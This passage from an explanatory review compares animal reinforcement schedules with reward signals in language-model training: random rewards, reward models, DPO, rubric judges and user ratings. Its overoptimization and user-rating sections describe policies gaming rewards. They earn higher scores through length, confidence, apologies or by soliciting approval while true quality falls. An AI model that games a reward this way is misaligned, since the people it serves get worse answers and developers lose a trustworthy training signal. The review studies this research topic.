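Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of such recall. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. During training, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Copying internal activity from the trained Qwen model's middle layers into the original model recovered much of the accuracy gain, but the same procedure did little in Llama. The researchers also report that adjusting particular neurons in these layers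 can strengthen or weaken the recall of memorized answers.

The perplexity measurements come from training that rewarded incorrect answers, so they are only indirect evidence about rewards assigned by coin toss. Yan and colleagues also saw a small improvement on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems without leaked answers that they used as a control. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that it was learning to set out its solutions properly, which would mean that memorization doesn't account for every gain, even in Qwen.

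Newly generated problems give a stronger test of whether leaked answers explain the gains from random rewards. Mao and colleagues generated arithmetic word problems and used them to train OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have published versions saved throughout its training. Yan and colleagues had found no sign of memorization in this model. In a version saved soon after training moved from general web text to a selected mixture with more task-focused data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced most of this gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from this stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Leaked answers can't explain these results, although familiarity with this type of problem might.

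Chen and colleagues favor model strength as the explanation. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so a coin flip rewards fewer of them by accident. As evidence, they cite the distilled Llama model, which improved, and a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, which didn't improve as much. On harder AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no clear progress, while two stronger models did. However, they note that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its gain there doesn't separate the two explanations.

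Their mathematics may explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but not why those rewards improve it. If n of G answers are right, they calculate the expected loss from random rewards as n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, this is 4 when half of the answers are right and 1.75 when either 2 or 14 are. The loss equals the signal that a true reward would have given, because random rewards give right answers no advantage on average. They also show that in strong models, more of the loss comes from right answers that go unrewarded than from wrong ones that earn a reward.

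Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model's strength from the effect of the quality of its answers. They took one version of OLMo-2 from the end of general training and another from soon after the change of data. Each version wrote a set of answers, and coin flips determined the rewards. Both versions then trained on both sets, so they learned from the same answers and rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

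| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, even though coin flips had rewarded the same wrong answers for both versions. Better answers also helped, since both versions gained more from the later version's set. Accidental rewards for wrong answers may therefore explain the difference between the sets, but not the difference between the learners. The earlier version was able to learn, since it gained 79.5 points on average when trained on its own answers with true rewards.

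The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised the accuracy of another version of OLMo-2 on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout training. The 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, so it is not a typical result.

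Contamination remains a good explanation for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but the OLMo results show that random rewards can work without it. They seem to help when the model can already switch easily to a better way of answering. Mao and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism but say it may be superficial, such as the model more reliably selecting answers it could already produce. Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

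The Python experiment by Rad and colleagues included a verifier that graded by coin toss, and the model trained with it gained only 0.6 points. A rise in test scores is weak evidence that a reward taught the model anything unless the same model fails to improve with random rewards. This matters for much of the research on grading errors, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

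### A yoked language model

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, asked how rewards that don't depend on a model's answers affect its later learning. He adapted a 1967 experiment in which Seligman and Maier gave pairs of dogs electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head. The other dog, a yoked control, had a panel that did nothing, and its shocks stopped when its partner's did. A day later, both dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had controlled their earlier shocks learned to jump, but most of the yoked dogs did not.

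Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. They later revised their explanation, arguing that passivity is the default response to such shocks and that the dogs with control had learned to overcome it.

A known weakness of yoking in animals is that the two animals are different individuals, and the outcomes fit the behaviour of the one that controls them. Two copies of a language model start out identical. Schulz used Qwen3-0.6B and trained only part of its last four layers.

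#### The first experiment

The models played a text game in which they chose A or B twice. Before the experiment, Schulz trained the starting model to answer B and then A. One copy, the contingent copy, then received a reward with probability 0.9 for that sequence and 0.1 for any other, so ΔP was 0.8. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. Choosing B first subtracted 0.2 from either copy's reward, to represent the effort of pressing the panel. Each copy played 512 games over 64 updates, and every update also included practice on a second game, which was the same for all copies.

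Across eight pairs, the contingent copies produced the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and the yoked copies did so in 634. The yoked copies mostly learned to avoid the penalty, and chose A twice in each of 2,369 games.

Schulz then kept only the weights of each copy and trained it on a new version of the game with different symbols. He did this separately for each of the four possible sequences. To measure learning, he averaged a copy's expected reward, minus costs, at several times during the 32 updates and subtracted its starting value. The contingent copies gained 4.02 points (hundredths of a unit of reward) more than their yoked twins, with a 95% interval from 2.76 to 5.16, and the difference was positive in all eight pairs.

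The contingent copies learned faster, and a head start doesn't fully explain why. For the two sequences that repeat one symbol, they began 2.36 and 0.88 percentage points behind the other copies in the probability of the right sequence, but after four updates they were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead. By the sixteenth update, both kinds of copy had reached about the same level.

The result held when Schulz trained eight new starting models (3.02 points) and when he used the larger Qwen3-1.7B (3.90 points). It was much weaker when the new game rewarded the reverse of the original sequence. In that case, the difference with the eight new starting models was 0.61 points, and its interval included zero.

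#### Benefit or harm?

The difference could mean that control had helped one copy or that the lack of it had harmed the other. Schulz therefore trained reference copies, which practised the second game but received no reward training. Contingent copies gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. Yoked copies gained 0.56 points more, which could easily be chance. Random rewards had done little or no harm, whereas uncontrollable shocks had left yoked dogs worse off than dogs that had never been shocked. The yoked copies had also learned to avoid the cost, so the comparison measures the net effect of random rewards and that learning.

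The contingent copies had practised one sequence far more than their twins, and practice alone might have helped. To test this, Schulz replayed each contingent copy's answers to another copy, which trained on them directly without the rewards for each game. These copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, or 88% of the contingent copies' benefit. In the first experiment, control may therefore have worked mostly by changing what the model practised.

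#### The second experiment

The second design removed the difference in practice between the two copies in each pair. Schulz wrote all the answers in advance and trained both copies on them in the same order. Each update used eight games, two of which contained the sequence B then A, and gave exactly two rewards. In the contingent copy, the rewards went to those two games, so ΔP was 1. In the other copy, they went to two games chosen at random, so ΔP was zero on average. Schulz did not penalize any answer.

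Both copies then learned a new task with three choices in a row and three options each time. They were shown the correct sequence directly instead of being rewarded for it. Over the first eight updates, the probability of the correct sequence rose 8.67 percentage points more in the contingent copies than in the others (interval 7.71 to 9.45), and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs. Because the answers and the number of rewards were the same, neither can explain the difference.

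The contingent copies started the new task 2.92 points higher. Schulz subtracted this lead, but a higher start can also make a probability rise faster, and the second experiment had no test to separate the two effects. For the first experiment, his test was a simplified mathematical model of each copy, built from its starting answers and how a small change in its weights would alter them. The model closely predicted the size of the differences. When he gave both twins the same response to weight changes but left their starting answers different, the predicted advantage almost disappeared.

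It is still uncertain whether contingency itself produced the benefit. In the second experiment, every update for the contingent copy favoured the same sequence, while the other copy's updates favoured different sequences and partly cancelled out. Any training with a consistent direction might have the same effect, which would fit the replay control's good results without following the rewards. Schulz names this as an open question. The reference copies also belong to the first experiment, so it is less clear whether the larger difference in the second arose because one copy benefited or the other was harmed.

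These were small models playing toy games for 64 updates, and they already followed the rewarded rule at the start. Schulz suggests that a noisy grader might make a large model slower to learn its next task, and that the slowdown would grow as rewards follow answers less closely. He has tested only the two extremes, rewards that always follow the answers and rewards that never do. He proposes assigning rewards at random for increasing shares of the prompts in real training runs, then measuring how fast each model learns something new.

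## Reward models trained on human preferences

Nobody can write an answer key for some requests, such as a letter of apology to a neighbour, so a verifier cannot score the responses. People can still say which of two letters they prefer, so developers train a reward model to predict such choices and then use its scores to train a policy. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

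### From comparisons to a score

Lambert treats InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, as the early standard. OpenAI first trained a language model on about 10,000 instructions paired with good responses. It then trained a reward model on comparisons between responses to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model responded to about 31,000 prompts and learned from the reward model's scores.

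A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use as their starting point. It gives the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B as

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A 70% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.85, because e^0.85 is about 0.7/0.3, and a 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.2.

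The training loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A. The average loss is 0.69 if the model scores both responses equally, 0.61 if it scores A higher by 0.85, and 0.95 if it scores A higher by 3. The loss is lowest when the gap between the scores matches the raters' split, and in this example a gap of 3 gives a higher loss than no gap.

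For a reward model trained on human preferences, only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 100 to all of those scores would leave the predicted preferences unchanged. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the scores have a slope but no meaningful elasticity, which depends on percentage changes.

### The objective

Training could ruin a capable language model in pursuit of a higher score, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy maximizes

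average score − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and their KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's responses y to prompts x. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes a penalty of 2.3β.

The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form. It gives each response a probability proportional to

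π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β)

A score gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.3 when β is 1 and by about 4,800 when β is 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore make the model almost always produce A rather than B, even though three in ten raters prefer B.

### From text to score

A fixed reward model always gives the same text the same score, and it does so as soon as the response is complete, so this link has no noise or delay. Each extra point of score adds one point of reward, however good the response already was. Before the drift penalty, the link is therefore ratio-like and doesn't saturate.

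A reward model also distinguishes between responses more finely than a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. Eight responses to one prompt will rarely get exactly the same score, so few groups should lack a learning signal. Like a verifier, though, a reward model gives one number for the whole response.

### From the raters' wishes to the score

The score depends less closely on what the raters want, partly because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in human-labelled data into ten categories. Most disagreements came from factors such as vague tasks or different tastes in style, but standard reward models treat disagreement as noise.

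Suppose 70% of raters want short answers, 30% want long ones, and all are certain of their preference. The reward model learns a reward gap of 0.85 between the two, the same gap it would learn if every rater were unsure and chose the short answer 70% of the time. Adding raters would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which situation produced it.

Random mistakes seem to do less harm. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human raters and drew its choices at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. About a third of the 300,000 labels differed from the noise-free choice, but the quality of the selected responses still grew with the amount of data in much the same pattern as without the noise.

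Reward models also make their own errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a reward model that came to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models that judge preferences favoured structured responses, such as lists, 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time.

Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can create the opposite preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer and a correct one. The correct answers were about 171 words long, and padded versions of them were about 477. An older model chose at random when both answers were of ordinary length, but favoured the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected data to remove the preference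 for length, penalized the padding and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a padded correct one.

All five models also favoured confident answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by finding and removing the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to each. The method worked less well for flattery, which had no such simple direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length alone can push the policy towards correlated features, most likely agreement with the user and a confident tone.

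### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, and one reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50 while another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both models rank the pair correctly, but the score difference used in the policy gradient is 80 times as large for the second.

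Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. The policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and the gradient of the response's log-probability, so its size can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. If the likely responses all get nearly the same score, the policy gradient must be small.

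Their main theorem adds that the gradient can't quickly recover. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times

V^(−1/3)

where V is the average reward variance at the start. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's score, and it holds however accurate the reward model is. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

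For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, they prove two further results. The first is that there is always a perfectly accurate reward model under which true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost entirely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others and ranks the others incorrectly. The second is that the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that singles out one excellent response helps a policy that sometimes produces it, but gives almost no signal to a policy that almost never does.

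To test this, Razin and colleagues used a strong public reward model as the "true" reward and trained five weaker ones on its choices. Some of the five learned from the policy's own responses and others from responses by different models. The researchers also narrowed the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing any ranking. They put all scores on a common scale, since multiplying scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold. The table omits two of the weaker models.

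| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model trained on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with narrowed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

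A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly when trained with the narrowed true reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, it improved faster with one of the less accurate reward models than with the original true reward. With longer training, true reward levels off sooner under a less accurate reward model and may fall.

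After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures cover only six rewards: the five weaker models and the narrowed true reward. The narrowed reward combined perfect accuracy with low variance by design, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. In another experiment, a public reward model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so true reward didn't rise to match.

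The theorem covers the ordinary policy gradient, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation may weaken the effect. Accuracy matters more in best-of-n sampling, where a program samples n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the ranking affects that choice, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimization goes on too long. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized against the smaller models, with PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the large model's score as the true reward.

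True reward rose, flattened and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is no longer the weight of the drift penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The table shows true reward as a share of its peak, alongside a one-minute variable-interval schedule on which 30 responses a minute is treated as equivalent to the peak distance.

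| Distance, relative to the peak | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n | Interval schedule, rewards per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 44% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 75% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 61% | 0% | 0.98 |

Up to the peak, the curves for true reward look much like saturation. Past the peak, true reward falls, whereas pressing faster on an interval schedule never reduces the food an animal gets. The animal also receives the reward that levels off, but the policy never receives the true reward. The reward it does receive keeps rising, so nothing in that reward discourages further optimization.

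Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Noise alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, choosing responses that score two points higher raises the true reward by one point on average, so the true reward keeps rising with the score.

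An imperfect reward model doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is wrong by the same amount for every response does no harm, because the ranking stays correct. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the decline in true reward. A stronger drift penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. True reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

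Aouad and colleagues derived a limit that comes closer to saturation. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed roughly

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, and M is the number of comparisons. (This version assumes that every response in the data could answer every prompt.) M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the data carry no information about the rest, so the best possible policy picks the best of those 2M.

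With 1,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations. A divergence of 7.6 is enough to allow this, and more divergence can't raise the limit. A million comparisons raise it only to 5.4 standard deviations. Most of the saturation therefore comes from the amount of preference data, not from a timer.

Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak true reward for each value. With the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The raters were simulated, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing responses, so they didn't test the formula on a policy in training.

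Fresh comparisons can raise the limit. According to a formula that Gao and colleagues derived under simplifying assumptions, splitting the distance to the single-round peak into two rounds, each with a new reward model, would multiply the gain by 1.7, three rounds by 2.1, and four by 2.4. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds with small models and simulated raters. Overoptimization tended to decrease, especially when each new reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The opportunity for more reward returned only when the raters made more comparisons, not with the passage of time as on an interval schedule.

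### Adding saturation on purpose

Some developers transform the reward model's score so that the reward given to the policy levels off as the score rises. Wang and colleagues choose a reference response for each prompt and use the logarithm of the predicted probability that the policy's response would be preferred to it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability without taking the logarithm.

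| Chance of beating the reference | Raw score gap | Logarithm of the chance | The chance itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.20 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | −0.001 | 0.999 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points to the raw score but less than 0.01 to either transformed reward. With a drift penalty of weight 1, training on the raw score multiplies the starting model's ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by 10, while training on the logarithm multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such good responses apart. The logarithm still rewards improving a bad response almost as much as the raw score does.

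Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass through the data. An AI judge, correcting for length, preferred the model's responses to the starting model's 70.8% of the time after training with the bounded reward, but only 0.1% of the time after training with the raw score, which means the raw-score training had broken down completely. Fu and colleagues trace part of the problem to PPO's critic, which has trouble predicting very large rewards. Bounding the reward helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, so the contrast in this one setting exaggerates the general effect of saturation.

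A bound on the scores also has to be fixed. A method that limited scores to a band around their running average won none of the comparisons, probably because the band rose with the scores.

### Preference optimization on fixed data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The formula for the best policy can be turned round to give the score in terms of the policy:

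r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, using the same loss that trains a reward model. To match a 70% preference with β at 0.1, the policy has to multiply the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by the same factor of 4,800 as before.

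In the basic method, all the responses come from a fixed collection, and the policy's own outputs receive no reward during training. No reward schedule describes this, because the policy's outputs don't affect what happens next. The preferences do depend on the responses in the data, so the method isn't a yoked control either. It resembles the second experiment by Schulz, who wrote all the answers in advance.

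True reward also rises and then falls in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true reward and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted DPO and related methods well. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that the decline can begin before the policy has completed one pass through the data.

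Developers can make the preference data reflect the policy's own behaviour by collecting preferences on its outputs. Lambert gives the example of Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose second training stage used about a million preference pairs of this kind.

### AI judges and rubrics

A language model can also act as the judge, often using a rubric that lists criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. With ten equally weighted criteria, meeting seven gives a reward of 0.7, and each additional one adds 0.1. The reward is ratio-like until all the criteria are met, but exceeding a criterion adds nothing.

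In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical rubrics, using a cheap AI judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another company graded the model on a separate medical test. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

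The stronger judge's scores aren't ground truth, and Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap. However, a judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The model's answers also became more uniform and template-like. Late in training, the model earned about 98% of the available reward on its medical training prompts, so a reward near its maximum didn't prevent the decline. GRPO may have contributed by enlarging the small differences in reward that remained.

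Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. This deliberately adds noise, mostly to the reward of responses that depend on a single criterion. With half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

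Rubrics can also reward length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that require something to be present. Longer answers met more of these criteria.

### Ratings from live users

A developer can instead use ratings from a model's users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a response. These ratings apply to the current policy's responses, so they avoid the main weakness of fixed data, but most responses may get no rating.

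Suppose satisfied users press thumbs-up 2% of the time, worth +1, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 4% of the time, worth −1. A response that satisfies 80% of users receives an average reward of 0.008. Each additional percentage point of satisfied users adds 0.0006, so the reward rises linearly, as on a ratio schedule. The reward is also very noisy. A developer comparing a version that satisfies 80% of users with one that satisfies 75% needs about 22,000 responses from each before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If everyone rated, about 560 from each would be enough.

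The policy can also affect which users leave ratings. If a friendly closing line made satisfied users twice as likely to press the button without satisfying any more users, the average reward would triple to 0.024. The policy would then gain more reward by asking for approval than by improving its answers.

User ratings can create a real interval schedule. If an app asks each user for a rating at most once a week, further responses in the same week bring no more ratings, though the score a user gives still depends on the response.

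### How tight is each link?

When the reward model is fixed, the link between the policy's text and its score is tight and ratio-like. It is interval-like only in that a developer can make the score flatten, and even then no reward builds up while the policy waits. DPO on fixed data has no such link during training because the policy's own text gets no score.

Early in training, a higher score usually means a better response. At the peak of the curve, a further rise in score brings no improvement, and beyond it the response gets worse, much as training on a verifier with a negative J makes a policy worse. Free reward is the closest match among the four kinds of weak link, because a response can earn points through length, confidence or an apology without giving raters what they want. The reward model also turns disagreement among raters into a fixed gap that more policy training can't average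 out.

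## Where the comparison with animal schedules fails

A machine with a ratio-like reward may not learn as a rat does on a ratio schedule. The rat decides when to press its lever and eats the food it earns, whereas a language model answers whenever a prompt arrives and usually doesn't receive its reward as input. Psychologists also disagree about why ratio and interval schedules affect animals differently, and some experiments suggest that the slope of the feedback function isn't the reason.

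### Pauses between responses

An interval schedule limits a rat's reward per minute and makes a press more likely to produce a reward after a pause. Most machine agents act at every step, so their reward functions can reproduce only the limit on reward rate, unless the task contains something that replenishes.

Psychologists have a schedule that does the same for rats, the regulated-probability interval (RPI) schedule. After each press, the computer adds up how long the last m pauses between presses took. If they took t seconds and the schedule's average interval is T seconds, the chance that the next press pays is

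P = t/(Tm)

Suppose T is 60 seconds, m is 50 and a rat presses every two seconds. Then t is 100 seconds and each press has a 1 in 30 chance of reward, which gives one reward a minute. If the rat presses twice as fast, the chance per press halves and it still gets one reward a minute. A single 12-second pause raises the chance for the next press only from 3.3% to 3.7%. On an ordinary variable-interval schedule of one minute, the same pause would raise it to 18%.

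In *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018) trained three groups of 12 rats. The first group worked on a VR 20 schedule throughout. The second worked on an RPI schedule that copied the times between the first group's rewards, so both groups earned food at about the same rate. The third began on VR 10 and later moved to an ordinary interval schedule that also copied those times.

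At the end of the first phase, the RPI rats pressed about as fast as the VR 20 rats. In the second phase, the rats on the ordinary interval schedule pressed more slowly than either of the other groups. That was the only schedule on which rewards tended to follow longer pauses than usual, by 3.3 seconds on average. The extra reward for waiting seems to have slowed the rats, while the limit on reward had no noticeable effect on their speed.

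The evidence on RPI schedules is thin. Pérez and colleagues found no clear difference between how rats respond on RPI and ratio schedules, but with groups of 12 they could have missed a small one. Tanno and Sakagami got a similar result in 2008 with four rats, but Dawson and Dickinson found in 1990 that rats pulled a chain faster on a ratio schedule than on an RPI schedule. A robot's capped speed reward resembles an RPI schedule in that it levels off but doesn't reward waiting. If Pérez and colleagues are right, rats behave on such a schedule much as they do on a ratio schedule.

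### Programmed and experienced contingency

An experimenter programs a contingency, but an animal can learn about it only from what happens when its own behaviour varies. Suppose a rat on a ratio schedule has a chance q of reward per press, and the number of presses in each 20-second sample has mean μ and variance v. The correlation between presses and rewards across samples is then

√(qv/(qv + μ(1 − q)))

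On VR 20, with an average of ten presses per sample, the correlation is 0.34 if the number of presses has a standard deviation of five, but only 0.07 if the rat presses so steadily that the standard deviation is one. Perez and Dickinson's simulated animal remembers only 20 samples, so chance alone typically moves the correlation by about 0.23. The steady rat would have almost no evidence that pressing faster earns more, although the slope of the feedback function is 1/20 in both cases.

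Pérez and his colleagues calculated the correlations their rats had experienced. Early in training, the correlation was higher on VR 10 than on VR 20, but the VR 10 correlation soon fell to about zero as the rats settled into fast, steady pressing. By the end of the second phase, it was close to zero in all three groups, with no detectable difference between the ratio and interval schedules.

Something similar happens in GRPO when a model solves a problem 99% of the time, because most groups then contain only right answers and give no training signal. In both cases, success removes the variation needed to detect the contingency. However, the rat now responds uniformly and still gets irregular rewards, whereas the model gets uniform rewards for answers that may still differ in wording and method.

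In Perez and Dickinson's theory, an animal that stops experiencing the correlation gradually shifts from goal-directed pressing to habit. In GRPO, by contrast, a later mistake still produces a strong correction. Engineers can also restore the signal by choosing harder problems, whereas the animal would have to vary how fast it presses.

### Why do the schedules differ?

The low correlations count against the theory that animals learn from the correlation between response rate and reward rate, but don't refute it. Pérez and his colleagues argue that the theory correctly predicts similar pressing on VR 20 and RPI schedules when the rats experience similar correlations. They also cite a 2006 study by Reed that used an interval schedule on which faster pressing earned proportionally more. With a stiff lever, rats pressed about as fast on this schedule as on a ratio schedule. With a light lever,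 they pressed faster on the ratio schedule, perhaps because rapid, steady pressing had made the correlation hard to detect.

A comparison of two interval schedules is harder to reconcile with the theory. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* (Yamada and Toda, 2023) describes an experiment in which DeRusso and colleagues trained mice on fixed-interval and variable-interval schedules. The formula B/(tB + 1) applies to both schedules if responses come at random, because its derivation uses only the average wait. Yet pressing became a habit on the variable-interval schedule and remained goal-directed on the fixed-interval one.

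DeRusso's team attributed the difference to contiguity, the closeness in time between responses and the next reward. Mice on a fixed interval press more as the reward approaches, so the average press comes closer to a reward. Mice on a variable interval can't predict the reward and spread their presses more evenly.

Uncertainty about when the reward will come could also explain the result, since only the variable interval is unpredictable. But *Reinforcer Predictability and Stimulus Salience Promote Discriminated Habit Learning* (Thrailkill, Michaud and Bouton, 2021) found that predictable rewards promoted habit in rats whose lever presses earned food only while a signal was present. Uncertainty therefore can't be a general cause of habits, though a signalled task may work differently from one in which the lever is always available.

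Yamada and Toda propose that ratio and interval schedules reward different sequences of behaviour. In their model, lever pressing, grooming, sniffing and other responses form a network, and learning determines the links between them. The simulated animal chooses a response for its reward and takes the shortest path through the network to that response. An interval schedule mostly rewards presses that follow some other activity, so the animal learns links from many activities to pressing. When the food loses its value, the animal stops choosing pressing as a goal but still presses on its way to other responses. A ratio schedule rewards a press equally often whatever came before it, so pressing gains fewer of these links.

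Yamada and Toda's model and the correlation theory make opposite predictions about habit on two-part schedules. Suppose food requires a one-minute interval and then an average of five more presses. Raising the pace from 30 to 60 presses a minute increases the reward rate by only 9%. If food instead requires an average of 30 presses and then a five-second interval, the same change increases it by 86%. The correlation theory predicts more habit on the first schedule, while their model predicts more on the second, which ends by rewarding a pause.

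In 1984 Peele and colleagues tested pigeons on schedules that combined a ratio and an interval requirement, in either order. The birds pecked faster when the ratio came last, although their overall reward rate depended mainly on the interval. This is evidence that what happens just before the reward matters, at least for response rate. Yamada and Toda say nobody has yet run the corresponding test for habits in animals.

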